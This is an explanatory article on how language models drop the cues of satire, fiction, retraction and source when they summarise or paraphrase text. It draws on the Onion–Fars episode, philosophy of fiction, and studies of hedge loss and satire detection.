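# How AI models lose the signs of satire, fiction, retraction and source when they rewrite text

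## What tells a reader how to take a text

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text. People use such models to answer questions, summarise documents and reword other people's writing. The text that the models learn from and look up includes jokes, novels, hoaxes and withdrawn research alongside sincere reports. Human readers tell these apart by cues such as the name of a newspaper, the words "a novel" on a cover or a retraction notice. A model can restate a text's content without these cues, and a reader may then take a joke for news.

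The problem is older than language models. In September 2012 The Onion, a satirical American newspaper, ran an article headlined "Gallup Poll: Rural Whites Prefer Ahmadinejad To Obama". On The Onion's own site, readers saw it under the masthead and among other absurd headlines. A few days later Fars, a semi-official Iranian news agency, republished it as fact. Keyser (2012), in *Iran takes Onion spoof as fact*, found that Fars had copied the article word for word, except that it cut a description of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, as a Holocaust denier who had had political prisoners executed. The Fars text, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Iranian News Agency Copies the Onion*, opens with the dateline "TEHRAN (FNA)" and does not mention The Onion. Gallup told the American broadcaster VOA that it had never conducted such a poll.

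A one-sentence summary of the article would be that, according to a Gallup poll, most rural white Americans would rather vote for Ahmadinejad than for Barack Obama. That sentence is clear and specific, credits a real polling company, and contains no sign of a joke. The longer Fars version kept some of the humour, including a line in which 60 percent of rural whites respect Ahmadinejad for not hiding that he is Muslim. That line plays on a false American rumour about Obama's religion, and a reader who has never heard the rumour will see only an odd statistic.

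### The signals and where they sit

A genre signal is any cue that a text is meant as satire, fiction, parody or opinion rather than literal fact. A status signal is any cue that a text has been retracted, corrected or superseded since publication. A provenance signal is any cue to who produced a text, where and when it appeared, and which intermediaries passed it on.

Genre, provenance and status are set at different times. The author settles the genre while writing, each republication adds to the provenance, and the status can change years later even if the text doesn't. One cue can also indicate two of these. The Onion's masthead shows everyone the provenance, but it shows the genre only to people who know the paper. When Fars replaced that masthead with its own dateline, it removed both signs. The item's status also changed, though a copy made before it was taken down wouldn't include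 the apology that the agency's editor-in-chief made that Sunday. International Business Times' *Iran News Agency Admits Onion Goof But Claims Ahmadinejad Would Beat Obama* quoted a statement in which the editor said the item had come down in under two hours.

How well a signal survives copying depends largely on where it sits.

| | In the wording | Around the text | Outside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
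| Genre | Absurd events, a deadpan tone, a punchline | A section label such as "Satire" or "Opinion"; the words "a novel" on a cover | Common knowledge that The Onion jokes |
| Status | Usually nothing, since the author wrote before the change | A retraction watermark; a correction note | A database of retracted papers; an apology on another page |
| Provenance | "Gallup found"; a dateline | Masthead, byline, web address, date | Archives; the original from which someone copied |

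Most satirical news articles can be recognised from their full text, even without the masthead. Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut (2017), in *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, collected more than 16,000 articles from openly satirical sites and more than 160,000 from ordinary news outlets. They removed the headline, date and author from each article and trained a neural network to classify the remaining text. On satirical sites that were not in its training data, the network identified 89.5% of the satirical articles, and 93.5% of the articles it flagged were satire. Part of this success may come from newsrooms' habits of length and layout rather than from the humour, since the genuine articles averaged 20 paragraphs and the satirical ones 12.

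Those figures are for whole articles. Yang and colleagues also observed that satirical cues tend to gather in certain paragraphs, while other paragraphs are there only to complete the piece, so an extract from the wrong paragraph looks like ordinary news. Single sentences are even harder to judge. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained one small language model on true news and another on satire, then measured how badly each predicted the words of a new text, which they called the surprise score. A routine sentence from a real report, in which an official declines to comment, scored 3.46 on the news model and 4.55 on the satire model. A satirical sentence about a man whose job is to rake the ocean waves flat scored almost the same on both, at 6.59 and 6.48. Another satirical sentence, about someone who watches a celebrity news programme alone while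 eating cold cereal, scored lower on the news model than on the satire model. Zhang and colleagues picked these sentences as illustrations, so they prove little about averages, but they show that a single sentence can contain little evidence of whether a text is satire. Their classifier did well by combining the scores of all the sentences in an article.

Anyone who copies only the words of a text loses the cues that surround it on the page. Other cues are not on the page at all, so the reader has to know them already or look them up.

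### Why a false sentence in a novel is not a lie

The Onion and Fars published nearly the same words, yet only Fars misinformed its readers. The philosopher John Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) gives the standard explanation. It compares a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in 1916. Both women use their words literally, but only Shanahan is making an assertion. She therefore commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it, she must be able to give evidence for it, and it must not be obvious to her and her readers already. If she breaks any of these rules, readers can fault her for error, lying, lack of evidence or pointlessness.

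None of the rules binds Murdoch, because she only pretends to assert. Searle distinguishes pretending that deceives from pretending that does not. A man who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deceiving people, but a man who pretends to be Nixon in a game of charades is not, and a novelist pretends in the second way. This is possible because writer and reader share conventions that suspend the usual ties between words and the world without changing what the words mean. "Red" in "Little Red Riding Hood" still means red. A liar needs no such conventions, because he makes a real assertion and breaks the rule of sincerity. Searle adds that a person who did not understand the conventions would think fiction was merely lying. Such a person might also make Fars's mistake and think it was true.

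Searle concluded that the author's intention makes a text fiction, not any feature of its syntax or meaning. Programs can still spot nine satirical articles in ten because they detect satirists' habits, though a writer can imitate or drop any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) reviews the features proposed as sure signs of fiction and finds exceptions to each. Even free indirect discourse, in which a third-person narrator slips into a character's thoughts, appears in Hemingway's journalism and Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*. The philosopher Stacie Friend's account is more useful to anyone who has to judge from the page. On her view, a feature can count for or against a genre without deciding the matter, and the reader weighs all the features together, including the author's known intentions.

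There are good objections to Searle's account as a definition of fiction. Gregory Currie pointed out that people also pretend to assert things when they mimic someone or speak ironically, and neither is writing fiction. That breadth is useful here because satire consists largely of mimicry and irony, and satirists, like novelists, don't commit themselves to the literal truth of their claims.

Searle was mainly concerned with the author, while David Lewis looked at people who talk about the story afterwards. "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" sounds true, although no such man existed. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, treated such remarks as short for longer ones that begin "In the Holmes stories". The prefix is an operator that turns a sentence φ into a new sentence, "In fiction F, φ", which can be true while φ is false. Lewis defined when the new sentence is true using possible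 worlds, the ways things might have been. Among the worlds where someone tells F as known fact, "In F, φ" is true if some world where φ holds is closer to the actual world than any where φ fails. It is therefore true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, though Conan Doyle never mentions it, because a world where he lacked one would differ from ours more than the stories require.

This first version makes too much true in a story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then it is true in the Holmes stories that he did. Lewis offered a second version that measures closeness from the beliefs openly shared in the community where the story arose. This avoids the problem of Napoleon's hairs, but it implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that is silent on the question. On either version, readers fill out a story with much from outside it, so fact and invention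 end up thoroughly mixed.

A writer restating a claim can't simply drop a prefix such as "in the Holmes stories", because nothing follows about φ from "In F, φ". People drop the prefix all the time in conversation, and it does no harm because the hearer knows who Holmes is and silently puts it back. Laundering means restating a claim from satire, fiction, a hoax or a retracted work as plain fact, without the cue a reader would need to put the prefix back. The term doesn't imply intent; the Fars editor called the item a mistake. It also applies beyond stories, since "in an Onion joke" and "according to a paper since retracted" serve the same purpose as "in the Holmes stories", and a hurried writer can lose them in the same way.

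Some claims from satire or fiction are easy to believe once they lose the signs of where they came from. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, allowed that fiction can lead readers to a truth by stating something they already had good evidence for. He warned that it can spread error in the same way, because people who have gathered misleading evidence may believe a falsehood as soon as someone states it. Fars is a fair example, since the agency did not withdraw the premise of the joke even while apologising, according to International Business Times.

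### Two questions that separate the cases

Most of the texts that cause trouble can be sorted by whether the author asserted the claim and whether the author or publisher still stands by it.

| Kind of text | Did the author assert the literal claim? | Does the author or publisher stand by it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Satire, parody, fiction | No | No, and neither ever did |
| Hoax | Yes, knowing it to be false | Outwardly yes, until exposure or confession |
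| Opinion | Yes, as a judgement | Usually yes |
| Retracted work | Yes | No: at least one of them has withdrawn it |

Satire, parody and fiction share a row because their different aims hardly matter to someone deciding whether to repeat a sentence as fact. A satirist ridicules something real, a parodist imitates a form or another writer, and a novelist tells a story.

A hoax can contain as much invention as a novel. In 1980 the journalist Janet Cooke published "Jimmy's World" in the *Washington Post*, much of it made up, and won a Pulitzer Prize that she later returned. The philosopher Harry Deutsch calls the story fiction masquerading as fact, because Cooke did everything a novelist does. It counts as non-fiction on accounts in Searle's tradition, because she meant her readers to believe it. The second classification is better for tracing signals, because the story had no genre signal for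 readers to miss. Only a later status signal, the news that the story was false, could have helped them.

The scheme is harder to apply to historical novels. *War and Peace* has invented characters, but its Russia and its Napoleon are the real ones. Searle's test is to ask what would count as a mistake. If Pierre Bezukhov never existed, Tolstoy has made no error, but if Conan Doyle sends Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route, he has made one. The two questions therefore have to be asked of individual sentences, because a label on the cover applies to the whole book. Treating every sentence in the novel the same way means either discarding sound history or believing in invented people. Non-fiction can raise the same problem. Edmund Morris put himself into *Dutch*, his authorised biography of Ronald Reagan, as a fictional narrator, and a sentence about that narrator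 needs a prefix that the book's classification does not supply.

Suppose next that a physicist posts a parody paper on a preprint server, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. The physicist isn't asserting the paper's claims, but its layout, identifier and abstract follow the same format as those of the serious papers beside it. These make it look serious, and only the wording signals that it is a parody. A summary of the abstract in sober prose could remove that signal entirely. In the Fars case the provenance had changed, but here it is accurate and still misleads.

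In *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift satirically proposes that the Irish poor sell their children as food in order to condemn how the Irish poor were treated. Searle allows that an author can convey a serious assertion through pretended ones in this way, even though the serious one appears nowhere in the text. A restatement of Swift's essay may wrongly report the cannibalism as a serious policy, or it may present the essay as only a joke and omit the argument. Labeling the essay "satire" without further explanation prevents only the first error.

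A retraction normally covers the whole paper, including sound background paragraphs that report what other researchers established. The retraction doesn't undermine those findings, which the researchers still stand by. But repeating one of them on the strength of the retracted paper is laundering, because the cue that the paper was retracted is missing, even if the claim is true. A writer can avoid this by citing the original work.

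### How a text reaches a model's answer

A text can influence what a language model writes if the model learned from it during training or if a system fetches it when someone asks a question.

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers gather text from web pages, books and other sources, and the model predicts each next word. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct words more probable. Developers then usually carry out fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as examples of good answers. The finished model keeps only the weights, which may retain a claim with or without its source. When preparing the training text, developers commonly extract the main text of a web page and discard the banners and menus around it, which contain many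 of the signs of a text's genre and source. If a journal retracts a paper after the developers have gathered their text, the weights cannot reflect the retraction until someone trains the model again.

The other route is retrieval. A system searches the web or a private collection when a question arrives and gives the results to the model as retrieved context for its reply. The well-known AI search answer that recommended eating rocks drew on an Onion article in this way. Retrieval can bring in the current version of a page, including any retraction notice, but it can also bring in an old copy from another site, or a paragraph without the web address and label above it. Such details partly determine whether a chatbot identifies a paper as retracted, which several research groups have tested.

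In either case, the model may then summarise, paraphrase or translate the text, or use it to answer a question. These are all forms of rewriting. Copying at least preserves the wording, as Fars did with most of The Onion's article, but rewriting replaces the wording too, so a signal reaches the new reader only if the model includes it in the new text.

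## What paraphrase and summarisation keep and drop

A model summarises an article in one pass, but the change is easier to follow as five operations: selecting passages, compressing them, making their tone more ordinary, merging them with material from elsewhere and rewording the result. A simple paraphrase may involve only rewording, while an AI search answer often involves all five.

| Operation | What happens to the text | Signals most at risk |
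|---|---|---|
| Selecting passages | Some paragraphs go forward and the rest stay behind | Jokes in the missing paragraphs; labels, bylines and notices around the text |
| Compressing | Each claim gets fewer words | Comic details; "may" and "suggests"; "according to" |
| Normalising tone | Odd or casual wording becomes standard prose | Exaggeration, incongruous words, informal asides |
| Merging sources | Claims from several texts become one account | Who said what, and with it the genre or status of each source |
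| Rewording | The same claim appears in other words | Wordplay; the exact strength of the claim |

Fars hardly went beyond the first row, so most of the jokes were still there for anyone who could recognise them.

### Selecting passages

A summary that selects passages from a satirical article can miss the jokes, because they tend to gather in a few paragraphs. Yang and colleagues built a classifier that gave each paragraph a weight, which determined how much it counted towards the classification of the whole article. They published one article with its weights, scaled from 0 to 1. It claims that the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) will make yet another version of *Anne of Green Gables*. The paragraph with a weight of 1.00 quotes a man introduced as the world's oldest child psychologist, who thinks children have had enough of stories in which things happen. In the paragraph with a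 weight of 0.00, critics accuse the CBC of preferring old successes to new ideas.

All four paragraphs that contain quotations have weights of 0.68 or more, and the four without quotations have 0.39 or less. A summary that keeps the events and discards the quotations would therefore lose material from the paragraphs with the highest weights. The opening announcement and the critics' complaint would together make a believable news item about a public broadcaster. If a retrieval system picked two of the eight paragraphs at random, it would miss every quotation about one time in five (6 of the 28 possible pairs). Real systems look for passages that match the question, which may make them miss the quotations more often, because the plain opening paragraph probably matches "Is the CBC making a new *Anne*?" better than the psychologist's remarks do.

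One article can't establish a rate. The weights also reflect what the network relied on, which may differ from what people find funny. For example, a paragraph about the show's appeal to "corseted and bonnet clad" young Canadians has a weight of only 0.04, though most readers would see the joke.

### How few words can carry the joke

A headline has no other paragraphs to mark it as satire. In *Reverse-Engineering Satire, or "Paper on Computational Humor Accepted despite Making Serious Advances"*, West and Horvitz (2019) created an online game in which players edited headlines from The Onion to make them pass for real news. Players scored higher for changing fewer words and for convincing the other players who rated the results. They produced 2,801 edited versions of 1,191 headlines. A third of these versions differed from the original by a single word, and 57% by at most two. Of the 1,806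 versions with at least two ratings, 36% were taken for serious news by most of their raters and 32% for satire. Raters split evenly on the rest.

About a third of the edits were deletions. Horvitz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting Serious about Humor*, give the example of "Scientists Discover Delicious New Species", which becomes an ordinary science headline without "Delicious". Most of the other edits were substitutions, as when a player turned "God diagnosed with bipolar disorder" into a plausible item about Bob Dylan. That substitution created a claim about Dylan that nobody had made, whereas a deletion leaves part of what the satirist wrote. Summarising involves a lot of deletion, so the deletions are the better guide to what a summary might do by accident.

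The joke's position also makes it easy to lose. When players succeeded by replacing a single phrase, that phrase was a noun phrase 89% of the time, and it was the last phrase of the headline more often than chance would predict. A writer who trims the end of a sentence or replaces an odd noun with a general one may therefore remove the joke without noticing.

Horvitz and colleagues later gave language models the same task, along with a few examples of good edits. Ten American students judged 100 headlines from each source as real, satirical or neither, with three students rating each headline.

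| Source of the headlines | Judged real | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 81% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 3.8 |
| Human players | 33% | 2.9 |
| Automatic word swaps | 30% | 2.7 |
| The Onion, unedited | 4% | – |

The automatic swaps are the most relevant to ordinary rewriting. They came from RoBERTa, a small model trained to guess hidden words, which had no instructions about humour. Where a word was much less probable than the model's best guess, the program replaced it with that guess. This did almost as well as the human players, although it produced more incoherent headlines. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that models are good at removing jokes and poor at writing them because they tend to replace incongruous twists with reasonable, probable words. If so, the same tendency should affect paraphrases, though more weakly, because a paraphrase is meant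 to stay close to the original.

There is some evidence that plain paraphrase smooths text. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) had two small models reword 5,000 Yelp reviews while preserving their sentiment. A classifier trained on tweets correctly labelled 82% of the original reviews as positive or negative, but 88% and 86% of the two sets of paraphrases. Shroff attributes this to the paraphrases losing the reviewers' quirks and expressing the sentiment more plainly. However, an older program that works from a word list did slightly worse on one set of paraphrases than on the originals. Shroff's sarcasm tests used separate, unparaphrased tweets, so they don't show whether sarcasm survives paraphrase.

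### Lost hedges and broader claims

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "suggests", that limits how strongly a writer commits to a claim. Hedges are as short as genre signals, and removing one usually leaves the sentence grammatical. Researchers have measured the loss of hedges much more thoroughly than the loss of jokes.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents. A rule-based program had extracted 9,184 medical findings from them, each with the words that set its certainty, such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia". The models either summarised the documents for another clinician or rewrote them for patients. Findings that appeared in the new text kept their original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. In another 38% to 45% of cases, the models stated the finding as definite. They hardly ever added doubt. Not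 all of these losses involve hedges, because about a third of the findings were firm denials such as "no evidence of". Reviewers also judged only 82% of a sample of the program's extractions correct.

Failure to recognise hedges doesn't seem to be the main reason the models don't preserve them. When Du and colleagues showed one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single finding and asked how certain the finding was, it chose the right level out of five 78% of the time. But when it summarised or rewrote text, it preserved the level in fewer than half of the findings it kept. All the outputs scored around 82% on a common automatic measure of text similarity, so a developer who relied on that measure would probably miss the problem.

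Dropping words to save space can't be the whole explanation either. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models from five families to paraphrase single sentences, where there is little to cut. The paraphrases changed the expressed certainty of scientific findings in 38% to 64% of cases, and in 44% to 75% when the prompt asked for the finding as *The New York Times* would report it. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though two were about even on scientific text. Differences in length did not fully account for the pattern.

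Another language model judged which text in each pair sounded more certain. Belem and colleagues compared its judgments with those of 129 people. The model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did. The people agreed with one another only weakly, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The two models that distorted news rewrites most often wrote like science journalists, with openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered". Human journalists do this too, but the same judge found changed certainty in only 24% of the published news versions of these findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had more information and other aims. Larger models were not reliably better. In the Claude family, the rate for news rewrites fell from 75% for the small Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

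Casual expressions of doubt may be especially likely to disappear. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that summaries of Japanese YouTube transcripts lost more conversational hedges than they gained formal ones. Jokes on web forums can depend on similar informal asides.

Summaries can also widen a claim without making it sound more certain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it met any of three conditions:

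- It made an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

In one case, a study had found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week time limit.

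For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models with experts who had summarised the same 100 articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a summary containing a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the ratio of the percentages would be smaller. If 20% of the experts' summaries contained a generalised conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 55% for the models.

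The criterion is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which many readers would not notice. The result also varied greatly by model. On medical abstracts, Llama 3.3 70B produced 56 to 73 more generalised conclusions per hundred texts than the abstracts contained, depending on the prompt, while the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

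Instructions help if they are specific. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Du and colleagues told models to preserve uncertain statements and add no interpretations of their own, which raised the share of findings with the right certainty to between 56% and 63% in summaries for clinicians. Belem and colleagues reduced distortion in news rewriting from 64% to 42% with a set of instructions that included preserving certainty. An instruction to preserve the genre might also help, but it would presumably still leave many failures.

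There is conflicting evidence about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend zero because the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower there than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues, however, found that models distorted certainty more at zero than with ordinary sampling. The two studies used different models and measured different properties, so each result may be right for its own case, and a low temperature may not protect every signal.

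### Merging sources

The main risk when a model merges sources is losing track of where each claim came from. If it combines an agency report, a blog and an Onion article in a paragraph that begins "Reports suggest", readers can't tell which claim came from The Onion and so can't discount it. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist for evaluating summaries, and one item is whether claims stay attached to particular people, studies or evidence, or turn into a broader consensus. The item defines the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

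In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) gave models 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They told the models that the articles were satire, allowed web searches, and asked for a factual description of the real event or phenomenon behind each article, then an explanation of the joke. About half of the answers from four small models got the lowest score for the factual description, often because they presented the article's invented people and events as real.

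One article was about a fictional girlfriend who pauses her scrolling to announce that she will read 20 books this year. A small model's rewrite added false provenance signals by describing her as an influencer with over 38,000 Instagram followers and a LinkedIn profile that showed a job in recruitment. In another answer, a model correctly named a Canadian skier who won gold at the 2026 Winter Olympics, but Gupta and colleagues judged that it accepted the joke's premise that Canada is a struggling outsider at winter sports.

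The format made such errors more likely because it required a factual description even when the joke was about something as vague as New Year's resolutions. More capable models also scored much higher. Two versions of GPT-5.6 averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5 for the description on 100 Betoota articles, while the small models averaged around 2 on the full set.

### Two measures

To compare rewriting systems, it helps to separate what readers recognise from what the text asserts.

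Retention is the share of readers who identify the genre from the rewrite, divided by the share who do so from the original:

retention = share identifying the genre from the rewrite ÷ share identifying it from the original

Retention divides the recognition rate for the rewrite by the rate for the original because readers sometimes misjudge originals. In West and Horvitz's game, only 65% of unedited Onion headlines were judged satirical by most of their raters, compared with 32% of edited headlines, so retention was about 0.5. This figure counts headlines instead of readers, and the players were removing the humour on purpose, so it illustrates the calculation but is weak evidence about ordinary summaries.

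Retention can exceed 1 if a model adds a helpful phrase such as "in a satirical article". It can also be misleadingly high if suspicious readers call everything satire. For 10% of the genuine headlines in the game, most raters judged the headline to be satirical. Any test therefore also needs some serious texts.

The laundering rate is the share of outputs that state a non-factual source's claim as fact, out of all outputs that draw on such a source. If a system gives 200 answers, 50 of which draw on satire, and 20 of those state the satirical claim as fact, its laundering rate is 40%, although only 10% of all its answers contain the error. Both numbers are useful, but the 10% depends on how often users ask about topics that satirists have covered.

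When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote plain summaries for clinicians, it turned 38% of the findings it kept into definite statements. Because it kept only half of all the findings, about 19% of the findings in the source documents became definite statements.

Someone has to judge whether an output states a claim as fact, as journalists did with AI assistants' news answers in a study by European public broadcasters. "The Onion reports that scientists have found a new species" is hard to classify because it names its source, but only readers who know The Onion will recognise the satire. Others will take it as a report. The laundering rate depends on how the judges classify such sentences, but retention can be measured by asking readers what they think they have read.

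### Rewriting a rewrite

Text often passes through several rewrites. For example, a website summarises an article, a search system summarises that summary, and a user asks for a shorter version. Some developers also train models on text that another model has already rephrased.

Suppose that a cue has a 0.8 probability of surviving each rewrite. Its chance of surviving three rewrites is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and its chance of surviving five is about 33%. This assumes that the rewrites are independent, so a cue that has survived two is no more likely to survive a third than a new cue would be.

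It is doubtful that every cue is equally likely to survive a rewrite. West and Horvitz found that some satirical headlines were so absurd that even large edits failed to make them serious, while others became serious when one adjective was deleted. Suppose that half of all cues always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.6. On average, 80% of cues survive the first rewrite, and about 61% survive three. If every cue had a 0.8 chance of surviving each rewrite, only about 51% would survive three. The difference arises because only the fragile cues can be lost, and fewer of them remain after each rewrite.

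Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came with the first paraphrase. For radiology reports, certainty kept rising with later paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, and no later paraphrase reversed it, about 67% of sentences would be more certain after five paraphrases. Even the radiology result is below that. This calculation therefore seems too pessimistic for a single model rewriting its own text, perhaps because the text already uses wording that the model would produce again.

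A text could change more when several systems rewrite it in turn. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports experiments in which models repeatedly translated a text into other languages and back. Longer chains of translation distorted the information more, and adding languages or models often made the distortion worse. The amount of distortion also depended on the intermediate language.

Successive rewrites can make a claim sound more or less certain. But if one of them drops The Onion's name or a retraction notice, a later model that sees only that rewrite can't restore it unless it recognises the claim from its training or looks up the original.

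### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure directly how well cues to satire or fiction survive ordinary paraphrase or summarisation. Horvitz and colleagues asked models to remove the humour, and Gupta and colleagues asked them to explain it. The studies of hedges do use ordinary rewriting tasks, but their percentages are not estimates for satire, because an article about an absurd event may remain recognisable as satire after every hedge has gone.

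A direct test would use satirical articles, short stories written as reports, and serious articles on similar subjects. All should be newer than the models' training data, since a model might otherwise recognise a famous Onion piece and label it from memory. Several models would paraphrase each text, summarise it in a paragraph and in a sentence, and answer a question from selected passages. Human writers would do the same tasks as a baseline.

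Each reader would see only one version of a text and say whether its author meant it as fact. The researchers could then calculate retention for each task and check whether readers were too suspicious of the serious articles. To measure the laundering rate, separate judges would mark which outputs stated an invented claim as fact.

Half of the source texts should include the publication's name and any genre label, and half only the body. Comparing the two groups would show how much the models rely on the label and how often they pass it on. Some of the rewrites should then go through further rounds with the same model or a different one. Tracking individual cues from round to round would show whether the share that survives three rounds is close to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8.

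## Recognising satire and acting on the recognition

A model can recognise satire and still repeat it as fact. Three abilities are involved: labelling a text as satire when asked, explaining what it mocks, and acting on that recognition without being asked, for example by telling the user that a claim is a joke. Laundering depends on whether the model acts, but most published scores measure labelling and explaining.

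Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, turned claims from satirical websites into ordinary questions. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. In a sample wrong answer, the model named Italy, cited "Le Monde and other news outlets", and said the units were part of a confidential plan agreed by Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni. If someone showed the same model the satirical article and asked whether it was a joke, it might well say yes, because that question directs it to the article's tone and premise. The original question takes the plan for granted and gives the model no reason to think about genre. A model could therefore label the article correctly and still tell another user that Italy planned to send the units.

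Le Jeune and colleagues didn't ask the models to label the articles, so this example is partly hypothetical. They did find a similar gap between recognition and output with stereotypes. All 17 models they tested wrote stories that linked characters' traits in debatable ways, such as consistently making manual labourers male. When the researchers described such patterns to the model that had produced them, it often rejected those involving gender, religion or profession as stereotypes.

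### Labelling satire

Labelling is hard when the model sees only one sentence. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (October 2026), Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues tested models on Romanian news sentences containing some English, German, French or Italian. Programs had made these sentences by translating parts of real ones. Annotators checked 715 and kept the 391 that were good enough, 218 satirical and 173 factual. The models had to label each sentence as satirical or factual.

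| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "satire" | 55.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B after fine-tuning on the task | 73.9% | 72.6% |

A model's F-score for a class is high only if the model finds most of the sentences in that class and is usually right when it assigns a sentence to it. Macro-F1 averages the F-scores of the two classes, so a program that always gives the same answer scores badly. GPT-6 Astra clearly did better than such a program on macro-F1, although its accuracy was less than four points higher. The models' ranking means little, because the 391 sentences are all variants of 50 originals.

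The mixing of languages explains little of the difficulty. On a larger test set, Gemma 4 31B labelled 70.2% of the original Romanian sentences correctly and 68.1% of the mixed ones. The main problem is probably how little information each sentence contains. Smădu and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags, so that models couldn't treat a particular politician's name as a sign of satire. One satirical example is just a tag for a person followed by the word "contemplative". Others are much easier, such as one in which two drunks break a shale gas pipeline and an excavator falls into magma.

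Models should score higher on English news satire, because it usually comes with real names, a headline and several paragraphs, and because models are trained on far more English than Romanian. Fine-tuning may also help less on satire from other sources, because some of the cues Gemma learned from it may be quirks of particular Romanian websites. Smădu and colleagues point out that earlier satire detectors sometimes relied on such quirks.

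Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for GPT-6 Astra or its rivals on English news satire. The available figures are mostly for older systems that classified whole articles. One of these, a network by Yang and colleagues, found about nine in ten satirical articles. *WISE* (2025) cites another system, built on handcrafted cues, with an F-score of around 0.87, and describes satire detection with newer kinds of language model as an open problem.

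Judging the degree of satire is harder than detecting it. Kasu, Biradar and Saumya (2025), in *Deceptive Humor*, had GPT-4o write humorous comments based on false claims, then tested whether models could grade the satire as low, moderate or high. The best model graded 44% of the English comments correctly, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common grade. But human annotators also often disagreed with GPT-4o's original grades, so the scale may be unclear.

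### Explaining what the satire mocks

To explain a joke, a model has to identify what the joke is about. Gupta and colleagues, whose small models often treated invented events as real, mainly compared two prompts for explaining articles from the Betoota Advocate and The Onion. One was a plain baseline, and the other used the literary critic Wayne Booth's idea of an unreliable narrator, whose account the reader isn't meant to accept. Booth distinguished the narrator from the implied author, meaning the values the whole text conveys. In the article about the girlfriend who will read 20 books, the narrator presents her announcement as a serious change, while the implied author treats it as more of the same behaviour.

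The narrator prompt had four steps. The model first chose one of four types of narrator:

- A naif misses what is obviously wrong.
- A clown presents failure or conflict as normal, or even good.
- A picaro treats selfish scheming as reasonable.
- A madman gets wildly worked up about something trivial.

It then described the narrator's surface account, stated what the implied author really meant and explained how the gap between them created the satire.

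Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers from 1 to 5. The narrator prompt improved explanations in 16 of 17 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B on The Onion, the average explanation score rose from 2.91 to 3.80. Its score for identifying the real event or phenomenon behind the joke rose much less, from 2.01 to 2.33. The prompt thus helped the model explain how the satire worked but gave it little more of the knowledge the joke relied on. The two versions of GPT-5.6 scored at least 4.9 for explanation with either prompt.

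Booth's theory may have contributed little to the gains. A prompt with the same four steps but no narrator terms produced larger gains than the narrator prompt in seven of eight comparisons, so the improvement probably came from dividing the task into steps. Two models also chose the same narrator for most of the 500 Onion articles. Llama chose the naif for 411, and Mistral 7B chose the madman for 343.

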